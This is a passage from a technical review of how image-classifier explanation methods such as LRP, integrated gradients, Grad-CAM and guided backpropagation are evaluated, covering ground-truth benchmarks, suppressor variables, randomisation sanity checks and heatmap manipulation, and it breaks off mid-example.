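*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used computer-drawn scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. The network receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. A different question about the same picture makes a different object relevant, so a method cannot do well by highlighting whatever stands out.

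Their main measure, mass accuracy, is the share of the heatmap's total that falls on the object in question:

mass accuracy = (sum of heatmap values on the target object) / (sum over the whole image)

Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie on the target, where K is the number of pixels the target covers. It ignores the size of the values. The network correctly answered 98.2% of nearly 40,000 questions about single objects, and Arras and colleagues left the wrong answers out of the results below.

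| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Share of mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

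LRP has a clear lead, but Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and reported the one that did best on these same questions. The best version of LRP used only positive contributions in every hidden layer, while using the epsilon rule throughout did very poorly. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour of the training images as its baseline but only 0.27 with black, which is worse than the plain gradient. Someone with an ordinary classifier has no known answers to use in choosing between versions. Samek, who worked on the study with Arras, was also one of LRP's inventors.

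The best way of combining the three colour channels usually involved squaring their values, which raises the mass accuracies. Two pixels with values of 3 and 1 have shares of 75% and 25%, but squaring changes these to 90% and 10%. A mass accuracy of 0.85 therefore does not mean that LRP assigned 85% of the score to the target. Grad-CAM has only one channel, so it did not get this advantage, and its grid is too coarse to outline small objects. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels (about 6% of the image), its rank accuracy rose to 0.55, level with the plain gradient.

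Scoring heatmaps with CLEVR-XAI relies on the assumption that the network uses mainly the target object. Arras and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparison using only questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The scores hardly changed, at 0.87 for LRP and 0.70 for integrated gradients. The network must use the target to answer such questions, but it may use other objects too. Finding the only tiny cyan sphere involves ruling out the other objects, and this network compares every pair of positions in the image. Most of the relevance that integrated gradients placed outside the target fell on other objects, so some of it may be correct, and nobody knows what score a perfectly faithful heatmap would get.

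### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured what the network used instead of assuming it. They drew 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Their program removes a beak by redrawing the scene without it, which avoids having to choose a baseline colour to cover it. The program also removed up to five random parts from half of the 50,000 training images, and any species that matched the remaining parts counted as correct during training. A bird without a beak is therefore a normal input for these networks.

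For each test image, Hesse and colleagues added up the heatmap's values over each part. They then removed the parts one at a time, recorded how far the score fell, and compared the two rankings:

correctness = (1 + rank correlation) / 2

A value of 1 means that the rankings were identical, and 0.5 means that they were unrelated.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
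| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| LRP adapted to transformers | – | – | 0.74 |

These are poor results for an easy task with only five parts to rank. On ResNet-50, every method scored close to 0.5. RISE did best on the transformer, perhaps because it hides random parts of the image and so measures something close to what the test measures.

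Hesse and colleagues averaged correctness with two other scores, completeness and contrastivity. Completeness measures whether the highlighted parts are enough for the classification and whether removing them changes it. Contrastivity measures whether the heatmap moves to the right parts when the user asks about another species. On this average, integrated gradients varied least, scoring 0.85, 0.81 and 0.82 on the three networks. Grad-CAM fell from 0.86 on VGG16 to 0.66 on the transformer, where LRP led with 0.86. Discarding the signs of integrated gradients lowered its contrastivity from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50 and from 0.91 to 0.74 on the transformer. The negative values evidently help show which parts do not belong to a species.

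The measured drops are accurate, but they show only the effect of removing one part at a time. Like other tests of this kind, this one misses redundant evidence, such as a beak and a tail that each identify the species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the network as if it processed each part separately, and this simplification may account for some of the low correctness scores.

### Grids of photographs

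*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) uses real photographs and networks trained on ImageNet. It extends the tests from *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022). The simplest test uses a two-by-two grid of photographs, and the score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell. Wróbel and colleagues also used this grid for DAVE.

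The network's input is the whole grid, so attribution in another cell is not necessarily a mistake. Fur in a photograph of one dog breed may raise the score of another breed. Rao and colleagues therefore rewired the network in a variant called DiFull. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately, and each cell has its own final layers with no connection to the other three cells. Any attribution outside the right cell is then certainly wrong. To make the test harder, they put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners.

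The plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP all scored close to 100%. A high score is only a minimum requirement, because no gradient can flow where there is no connection. A method could pass and still rank the pixels inside the right cell at random.

Grad-CAM failed this test because it gives each feature map a single weight. Suppose a feature map responds to dogs and has a value of 2 in each of the two cells that contain one, but only the top left dog affects the score, with a gradient of 1 in its cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all four cells, which gives the whole map a weight of 0.25. Both dogs then receive 0.5, although the second has no effect on the score. LayerCAM avoids this error because it weights each cell separately. RISE also did poorly, because it credits pixels in the other cells whenever a random mask reveals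 them together with the cell that affects the score.

On the ordinary grid, the order was almost the reverse. At the pixel level, the gradient-based methods and guided backpropagation were barely better than spreading attribution evenly, while LRP did well, as did Grad-CAM at its usual late layer. Rao and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because Grad-CAM explains only the last few layers. When they applied integrated gradients and gradient times input at the same late layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM.

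Blurring also removed much of the difference. On VGG19, integrated gradients computed at the pixels and then blurred with a wide filter beat Grad-CAM. The correlation between the two methods' scores also rose from 0.30 to 0.78, meaning they more often succeeded and failed on the same images. The individual pixel values of integrated gradients therefore seem noisy, but their totals over a region are informative. Blurring did not help gradient times input on networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers.

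LRP with the gamma rule did poorly when γ was 0.01 or below and well when it was 0.1 or above. Rao and colleagues think this is because favouring positive contributions preserves the signs that relevance has in the last layers, where locating the right cell is easy. The heatmap then reflects those layers and leaves out negative contributions in earlier layers.

They also built a network that shows the weakness of using only positive contributions. They added two neurons to the DiFull network, one equal to the total activity of the disconnected cells and the other equal to the negative of that total. The two cancel, so every score stays the same. But if the visible cell contributes 1 to the score and the new neurons contribute 99 and −99, the positive-only rule sends 99% of the relevance to cells that cannot affect the score. Training is unlikely to produce such a network, but the example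 shows that LRP's good result on DiFull does not hold for every network that computes the same function.

### Planted features

Another approach is to add a feature that predicts the class and check whether heatmaps highlight it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified 97% of pictures correctly when they showed only sky or bamboo.

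The experiment compared each heatmap with an ideal one that covered the whole background and left out the animal, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. Integrated gradients scored 0.70, gradient times input and a composite LRP both scored 0.69, the plain gradient 0.62 and guided backpropagation 0.58. VarGrad, a variant of SmoothGrad, scored only 0.075. But when the ideal heatmap was weighted by each method's own heatmap for the background alone, VarGrad came first with 0.98. This second comparison partly measures whether a method agrees with itself, so it is weak evidence that the heatmap is right.

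The first comparison also has a problem. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate with either the background or the animal alone. A network that can use the background may still use the animal, so a heatmap that includes the animal may be correct.

Zhou and colleagues fixed this by making the original content useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species and gave each one a new label at random. They then altered every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness of a region. A classifier that does not use the alteration should average no more than 50% accuracy on new photographs, so one that reaches 95% must use it. An unaltered region is also evidence for the negative label, so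 they expected heatmaps to highlight the region in both classes.

Of the 100 networks trained, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed nearly all its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% there, but the regions covered 40% of the picture on average, so an even spread would have scored 40%.

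This design guarantees that the network uses the planted feature, which neither CLEVR-XAI nor the sky and bamboo pictures can fully do, but the network could still use other parts of the picture. For example, to decide whether someone has brightened a region, it might compare that region with the rest of the picture. The rest would then help the network interpret the region, even though it has no connection with the label. The missing 31% is therefore an upper limit on SHAP's error.

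### Other known faults

Adebayo and colleagues also tested faults that have no particular location in the image. They gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, then compared heatmaps of the same image from a network trained with its correct label and one trained with its incorrect label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a heatmap is unlikely to reveal a mislabelled example. The heatmaps could still be faithful, because a network that has learned to label one particular dog as a bird may base that label on the part of the image showing the dog.

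In another test, they explained pictures of clothing using a network trained on handwritten digits. The plain gradient's heatmaps had a visual similarity of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothing, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was 0.001. Two heatmaps can evidently look alike while ranking the pixels in unrelated ways. This is a reason to be careful with the background results too, which used the same measure of visual similarity.

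### Pixels that help without carrying information

The brightness example is a case of a more general problem. Suppose pixel one records a signal plus background light, and pixel two records only the background light. The signal determines the class, and the background has nothing to do with it. A network can recover the signal exactly by subtracting:

score = pixel one − pixel two

If the signal is 1 and the background is 3, the pixels are 4 and 3 and the score is 1. Gradient times input gives 4 for pixel one and −3 for pixel two. Basic LRP, integrated gradients from a black baseline and single-pixel deletion give the same values because the network is linear. Yet someone who saw only pixel two could guess the class no better than chance.

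*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a similar example, in which pixel two is a suppressor, a variable that is unrelated to the class but helps a model remove noise from another variable. The paper defines a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class. By this definition, the −3 is a false positive. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists practical consequences. A method that highlights suppressors cannot show which features are related to the class, so it cannot identify a misleading shortcut. Changing a suppressor may also change the network's answer without changing the object in the picture.

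The credit can be even more misleading if background light darkens pixel one instead of brightening it. Pixel one is then the signal minus the background, and the network has to add the two pixels. With a signal of 4 and a background of 3, the pixels are 1 and 3, so gradient times input gives three quarters of the score to the pixel unrelated to the class. The positive-only LRP rule does the same.

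Kindermans and others designed PatternNet and PatternAttribution for this problem in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). According to *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019), both methods learn a signal direction, called a pattern, for each neuron. A weight describes how a neuron extracts its signal, while a pattern describes how the inputs change when the signal changes. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), which applies the methods to brain recordings, derives the pattern from covariances in the data:

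pattern for input i = covariance(x_i, y) / variance(y)

Here y is the neuron's output, which in the subtracting network is the signal. When the signal rises by 1, pixel one also rises by 1, and pixel two does not change with it, so the pattern is 1 and 0.

PatternNet passes these patterns back instead of the weights and highlights only pixel one. PatternAttribution builds on deep Taylor decomposition and looks for a root point by moving along the pattern. From pixel values of 4 and 3, it reaches 3 and 3, the same background without the signal. Pixel one then receives the whole score of 1, and pixel two receives nothing. In the network that adds the pixels, pixel one receives all 4.

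Real networks are harder to explain with patterns, because a pattern describes an average linear relationship over the training data, which may not hold for a particular photograph. In the test with sky and bamboo backgrounds, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored 0.51 and 0.44, lower than most other methods. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in the upper layers of VGG-16, the heatmaps from both methods barely changed.

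*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a newer method that finds patterns for one image at a time. It starts from a linear approximation of the network near the image, which can come from LIME, KernelSHAP or gradients, and converts the approximation's weights into a pattern. After extensive tuning, PatternLocal credited fewer irrelevant features than other methods on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark that includes non-linear tasks.

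### Is the suppressor a mistake?

However, the network does use pixel two. Blacking it out changes the score from 1 to 4, as the −3 attributed to it predicts. Pixel two is also informative when combined with pixel one. A value of 4 in pixel one could come from many different signals, but if pixel two is 3, the signal must be 1.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) in effect accepts the first part of this reply. It distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its relationship to the class, and acknowledges that suppressors can reduce a model's errors. But it argues that only features related to the class should count as important.

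If faithfulness means accurately describing what the network computes, gradient times input is faithful here and PatternAttribution leaves something out. An engineer needs the −3 to know what happens if the sensor behind pixel two breaks, while the 1 and 0 are what a doctor needs to know which parts of a scan are signs of disease. The false positive arises only when someone uses the gradient times input heatmap to answer the doctor's question, as people often do.

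Input optimisation does not resolve the question. In the subtracting network, a preservation mask with a black baseline would keep pixel one and hide pixel two, the suppressor, but only because hiding it raises the score to 4. In the adding network, the mask would have to keep both pixels to hold the score at 4. Activation maximisation would make pixel one white and pixel two black in the subtracting network, as if a dark pixel two were typical of the class.

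### Watermarks with and without meaning

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether this matters for photographs. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it did not appear at all. The table gives the probability that a network rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat:

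| Training pictures | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first kind of network performed worse when the watermark stopped predicting the class, which shows that it relied on the watermark. Training did not reward the second kind for using it.

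Clark and colleagues then made heatmaps with deconvolution, integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, and Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values. They measured the average attribution in the watermark's area relative to the average for the whole picture. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. The watermark stood out even in heatmaps of networks trained on pictures without watermarks, and the heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge detector that does not use the network.

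Multiplying by the input may cause part of the effect. When Clark and colleagues stored bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones, the watermark received much less attribution, as with the black ball in the earlier example. They also discarded the signs of the attributions, so their results do not show whether signed heatmaps would have separated the three kinds of network better.

The experiment does not prove that the heatmaps were unfaithful. Watermarks lowered the result of the networks trained without them from 0.90 to 0.85 when most test images of dogs had one. The second kind of network may have treated the watermark as a suppressor, learning to subtract it from the fur underneath. But a user seeing a bright watermark in one of these heatmaps could not tell whether the network had learned a shortcut. This is a serious limitation because finding shortcuts is one of the main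 reasons for making heatmaps.

### From designed tasks to photographs

The rankings from these experiments do not agree well enough to carry over directly. Grad-CAM came last on CLEVR-XAI but first for correctness on FunnyBirds with VGG16. LRP came first on CLEVR-XAI and did well on the grids, but mostly with settings that favour positive contributions. The most consistent result is that integrated gradients with a suitable baseline does at least as well as gradient times input. The experiments also used different networks. CLEVR-XAI used one small network with four convolutional layers, and Nishankar and colleagues found that even on ordinary photographs, the ranking on one network is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

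Hesse and colleagues made their birds more realistic, with textured parts and photographs as backgrounds, and found that this hardly affected the results because the networks had learned to ignore the additions. In ordinary photographs, however, the background often helps to predict the class, and a class may have dozens of overlapping clues instead of five separate parts.

A method's failures in these experiments are a better guide to how it behaves elsewhere than its successes. Grad-CAM goes wrong on the disconnected grid because it averages the gradient over a whole feature map, and it does the same for every photograph. LRP's success on cubes and spheres has no such general cause, so LRP might not succeed on another network or with another propagation rule.

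Another difference is that researchers who plant a feature know where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations often reveal misleading signals that someone already suspects, but seem less likely to reveal unexpected ones. A user who suspects a watermark can test its effect on the scores directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues propose, without a heatmap.

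## Tests that alter the network or the image

The randomisation test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and checks whether its heatmaps change. Researchers can also keep the network fixed and alter the photograph too slightly to affect the score. Most people would expect the heatmap to stay the same too. Neither test requires knowing which pixels the heatmap should highlight, unlike experiments with planted features.

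### Replacing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights in the last layer of a trained Inception v3 network with random values, then worked back towards the input in 17 stages until no learned weights remained. At each stage, they compared the heatmaps with the originals. They repeated the test on small networks that classified digits and clothing.

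One measure was the correlation between the pixel rankings of the two heatmaps. Another was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches and equals 1 for identical images.

The heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random. Those from guided backpropagation did not appear to change at any stage, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf later found in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) that a bug had kept them identical for the early layers. In their corrected version, the heatmap still did not change when only the last layer was random, even though the class scores were then meaningless.

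With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible through many stages of randomisation. The pixel rankings also stayed similar if the comparison ignored the signs of the attributions, but with signs the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the surviving outline to the multiplication by the photograph. Black pixels stored as zero always get an attribution of zero, so a digit on a black background stays recognisable even when the gradients are random.

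Another test used networks trained to reproduce shuffled training labels with over 95% accuracy. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave clearly different heatmaps for these networks than for networks trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive values to most of a digit, so its heatmap could easily have been mistaken for a real explanation.

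Some heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues explain how this can happen in a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby neurons are active. In a uniform area, the same neurons are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, different neurons are active and the gradient changes. Even a convolutional network with random weights can therefore produce a gradient that traces outlines.

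### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Guided backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the neuron was active and the signal is positive. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved that this rule approximately reconstructs the input image in a simple network with random weights.

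For example, suppose four filters with weights (1, 3), (3, −1), (−1, −3) and (−3, 1) process a patch of two pixels with values 2 and 1. The first two filters have weighted sums of 5 and are active, while the other two have sums of −5 and are inactive. If both active filters support the class equally, the backward pass adds their weights and gets (4, 2), which is twice the patch. Active filters share the patch as a common component because each has to match it to some extent.

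The true gradient also includes filters that count against the class. If the second active filter were one of these, the gradient would be (1, 3) − (3, −1) = (−2, 4), which does not resemble the patch. Guided backpropagation would discard that filter and return (1, 3). This is a poor copy of the patch, but with hundreds of random filters, enough remain for the errors to average out, so the result is close to the original image whichever class the user selects.

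Reconstructing the image is much easier with small filters. For colour filters 3 pixels wide and high, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse reconstruction than a convolutional network with 64 filters. Deconvolution produced noise in a simple random network, but it too reconstructed the image once they added a pooling layer.

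Training makes the reconstruction selective; in VGG-16, the trained convolutional layers filtered out much of the background. Nie and colleagues then kept these layers and randomised the fully connected layers, which hardly changed the heatmap. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on training mainly in the convolutional layers, which detect patterns, rather than in the fully connected layers, which combine those patterns into class scores.

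Heatmaps from deconvolution and guided backpropagation were insensitive to the class. Nie and colleagues compared heatmaps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and found that they differed far more for saliency maps than for the other two methods. In another example, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed greatly, while the other two heatmaps stayed almost the same.

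### How positive shares lose the class

LRP with α = 1 divides relevance using only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues show that this rule loses information about the class for a different reason. Each backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, in which each column gives the shares that one neuron passes to the neurons below it.

Suppose a network has two neurons per layer and the last two backward steps use these matrices, with semicolons separating the rows:

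U = [0.6 0.2 ; 0.4 0.8]

L = [0.7 0.4 ; 0.3 0.6]

The "cat" score of 10 goes entirely to the first upper neuron and the "dog" score of 10 to the second. The relevance then changes as follows:

| | Cat | Dog | Difference in first value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 10 |
| After U | 6, 4 | 2, 8 | 4 |
| After L | 5.8, 4.2 | 4.6, 5.4 | 1.2 |

The combined matrix is

L × U = [0.58 0.46 ; 0.42 0.54]

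Its columns are more alike than those of U or L because each is a weighted average of the columns of L, and averaging can only bring columns closer together. If the network had ten such steps, alternating between the two matrices, the cat and dog values would differ by less than 0.001.

Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one as more are multiplied together, provided the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. The columns of a rank-one matrix are all multiples of one another, so the matrix turns any relevance it receives into the same pattern, and only the pattern's strength and sign can vary. Orthogonal columns would prevent mixing because they would send relevance to separate neurons.

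As the backward pass moves from the output toward the input, the pattern depends increasingly on the early layers, and the later layers only rescale it. Yet the later layers determine whether the network outputs "cat" or "dog". The theorem describes an infinite product, but a real network has finitely many layers, so experiments are needed to determine how far the effect goes. Convolutional layers mix relevance only between nearby positions, which slows the process across the image.

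Negative shares can prevent the columns from merging. For example, if a matrix under the basic rule were S = [2 −1 ; −1 2], applying it twice would give

S × S = [5 −4 ; −4 5]

The difference between the columns grows from 3 to 9. More generally, the basic relevance-propagation rule equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, and Sixt and colleagues found no such convergence for the gradient. But growing differences can also make a heatmap noisy.

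DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other at every weighted sum. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT's heatmaps converged too. This result supports their explanation, because they changed only the part of the method that they thought prevented convergence. However, negative contributions do not always prevent it. LRP with α = 2 also has them, but its heatmaps still converged in the experiments.

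### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues ran three tests on 200 ImageNet photographs. They randomised the weights from the last layer down, compared heatmaps for the correct class and a random class, and sent random relevance back through the trained networks.

In the class comparison, the converging methods had structural similarities very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, LRP with α = 1 on VGG-16 gave almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After both heatmaps were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the total difference between them was 0.000371.

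The random-relevance test measures convergence most directly. Sixt and colleagues propagated pairs of unrelated random vectors back towards the pixels and measured how closely they aligned along the way, with 1 meaning the same direction. The alignment reached at least 0.99 for every modified backward pass except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, although LRP with α = 5 converged less strongly on VGG-16. For LRP with α = 1, the median alignment was above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network.

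Composite LRP uses the basic rule near the output, which delays the problem. On VGG-16, randomising the later weights changed its heatmaps, but mostly by making local areas brighter or dimmer. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the composite rules still converged across the whole image.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that people overlooked this behaviour because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a heatmap that highlights that object looks right even if it would be the same for every class. They also think class insensitivity may do little harm in some tasks, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease from scans, which may contain local signs of the disease and little conflicting evidence.

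### The case against ranking methods by the test

A method that generated random pixels would do extremely well on the randomisation test, because its heatmaps would have nothing in common before and after the weights changed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove this for structural similarity. If two patches have the same average value, their similarity is

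(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of patch 1 + variance of patch 2 + C)

where C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is negligible. A covariance of 0.6 gives a similarity of 0.6, while unrelated noise has a covariance of zero and a similarity of zero. A noisy method can therefore appear more sensitive to the weights than it is. This matters for plain gradients, since Balduzzi and colleagues found that gradients in deep networks can resemble white noise.

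Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the remaining lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, the lake cannot affect the output, whatever the weights in the upper layers. A faithful heatmap should therefore leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues illustrated this by randomising every weight above layer 12 of VGG-16. LRP still highlighted outlines and facial features and gave little relevance to water and grass.

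Strongly active neurons also tend to remain influential. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into another neuron, and every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other. If the weights are random, the weaker group has about a 6% chance of making the larger positive contribution, according to the theorem of Binder and colleagues. The proof covers a single neuron, but the heatmaps they examined showed the same tendency across whole networks.

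Residual networks keep even more of their original behaviour when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. LRP's heatmap barely changed, and the stable part came through the connection that bypasses the layer. A large change in the heatmap would have been misleading, because the network had not changed much.

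Their other argument comes from an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They replaced up to 30 highly ranked regions with blurred versions and recorded the effect on the class probability. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test had ranked guided backpropagation below the three methods it beat here.

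Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether the weights affect a heatmap at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass it. Most of them had helped to invent LRP and so had an interest in the outcome, but their argument about noise does not depend on LRP and seems correct.

### Which criticisms survive

This defence does not undermine the evidence on class sensitivity. Sixt and colleagues compared heatmaps for different classes on the same trained network, so their result does not depend on a randomisation that might have left part of the network unchanged. If the lower layers ignore a lake, a heatmap can justifiably leave it dark for every class, but that does not justify giving a cat's face and a dog's face the same relative importance for both classes. LRP with α = 1 in every layer is therefore a poor way to find out why a network chose one class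 over another.

The occlusion results are consistent with this. If a photograph shows only a dog, blurring the dog's most distinctive parts will usually lower the score of the correct class. A heatmap can locate those parts by highlighting the features that the network detects, even if it doesn't distinguish between classes. Guided backpropagation can therefore perform well in deletion tests and still be useless for comparing "cat" with "dog". A picture containing both animals would be a better test of whether a method distinguishes classes.

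*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports an experiment using pictures that combined two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to classify the shape and another the digit. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their heatmaps looked different from those of a random network. With a single object, the heatmaps of a trained and a random network may highlight the same outline.

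This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that trained convolutional layers determine which parts of the photograph guided backpropagation reconstructs. A network trained only on digits can learn to filter out shapes in those layers. The experiment shows that guided backpropagation can reveal which objects a network has learned to detect, but it does not show that the method can separate the evidence for different classes in one network.

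Researchers still use the original test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised a transformer's weights layer by layer and found that the heatmaps changed considerably. The paper takes this change to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". This goes too far, because a method that produced random noise would also give different heatmaps each time.

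Whether the comparison keeps the signs of the heatmap values can also affect the result. Binder and colleagues cite earlier work in which integrated gradients failed the test without signs but passed with them. Keeping the signs is reasonable, because when a pixel changes from evidence for a class to evidence against it, the explanation has really changed. A useful version of the test would therefore keep the signs, check that the network's output had also changed, and report only whether the heatmap changed.

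### Contrastive LRP

Another way to make heatmaps depend on the class is to subtract what the classes have in common. Gu, Yang and Tresp, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, call this contrastive LRP. To explain "zebra", they compute one heatmap for "zebra" and another for "not zebra", then keep only the positive differences:

contrastive relevance = max(0, relevance for zebra − relevance for not zebra)

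Contrastive LRP can start the second heatmap by spreading the zebra score over all the other classes or by reversing the signs of the zebra neuron's weights. In the cat and dog example above, subtracting the dog values from the cat values gives 1.2 and −1.2, so it would keep only the first neuron for "cat".

Gu and colleagues tested LRP on photographs containing both zebras and elephants. Ordinary LRP highlighted both animals whichever class they chose to explain, while contrastive LRP highlighted only the animal in that class. Contrastive LRP also located objects better than ordinary LRP in a test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs.

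They then covered a square of 9 by 9 pixels at the brightest point of each heatmap and measured the drop in the output for the correct class:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

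Contrastive LRP gained much more on AlexNet than on VGG16, where guided backpropagation still scored higher. But this test uses only the brightest point for the correct class, so it does not measure the improvement seen on the zebras and elephants.

Gu and colleagues attribute the original problem to the active ReLUs and the positions chosen in pooling layers, because these are the same for every class. This cannot be the full explanation, since the plain gradient uses the same ReLUs and positions but changes with the class. The rank-one theorem explains this difference better.

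If the backward pass has made two heatmaps nearly identical, subtracting one from the other magnifies the small difference between them but does not restore the lost information. Sixt and colleagues therefore regard contrastive LRP, which uses this subtraction, as more sensitive to the class but still subject to convergence. It is a useful fix for comparing classes, but its result explains a contrast and is no longer a division of the class score.

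*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents modified versions of gradient times input and LRP. Ordinary LRP heatmaps still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised, while the modified version lost much of that structure. The modified version is therefore more sensitive to the weights, but by the reasoning of Binder and colleagues, this does not show that its heatmap was more faithful to the trained network.

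### Redrawing a heatmap

Changing the photograph can alter a heatmap without altering the network. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for small changes that would replace a photograph's heatmap with one of their choice. They minimised

‖heatmap − target heatmap‖² + γ × ‖output − original output‖²

where γ controls how strongly the search protects the network's output. In one example, the photograph showed a dog and the target was the heatmap of a cat. In another, the new heatmap spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

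Altering a photograph to change its explanation is a form of input optimisation, but ReLUs make the search difficult. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within small regions, so its rate of change is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. Dombrowski and colleagues temporarily replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth function of similar shape, and then tested the altered photographs on the original network.

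The test used 100 photographs for each of six methods on VGG-16: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. All six produced heatmaps close to the target, although the photographs looked almost unchanged and their predicted classes stayed the same. The median change in the output was about 0.001. Tests on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 gave similar results.

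The two-pixel network from the earlier sections shows one way this can happen. Its car score is ReLU(3 × left + right) + 4 × ReLU(2 × left − right). With the right pixel at 1.0, neuron B switches on when the left pixel passes 0.5:

| | Left pixel 0.499 | Left pixel 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| Car score | 2.497 | 2.511 |
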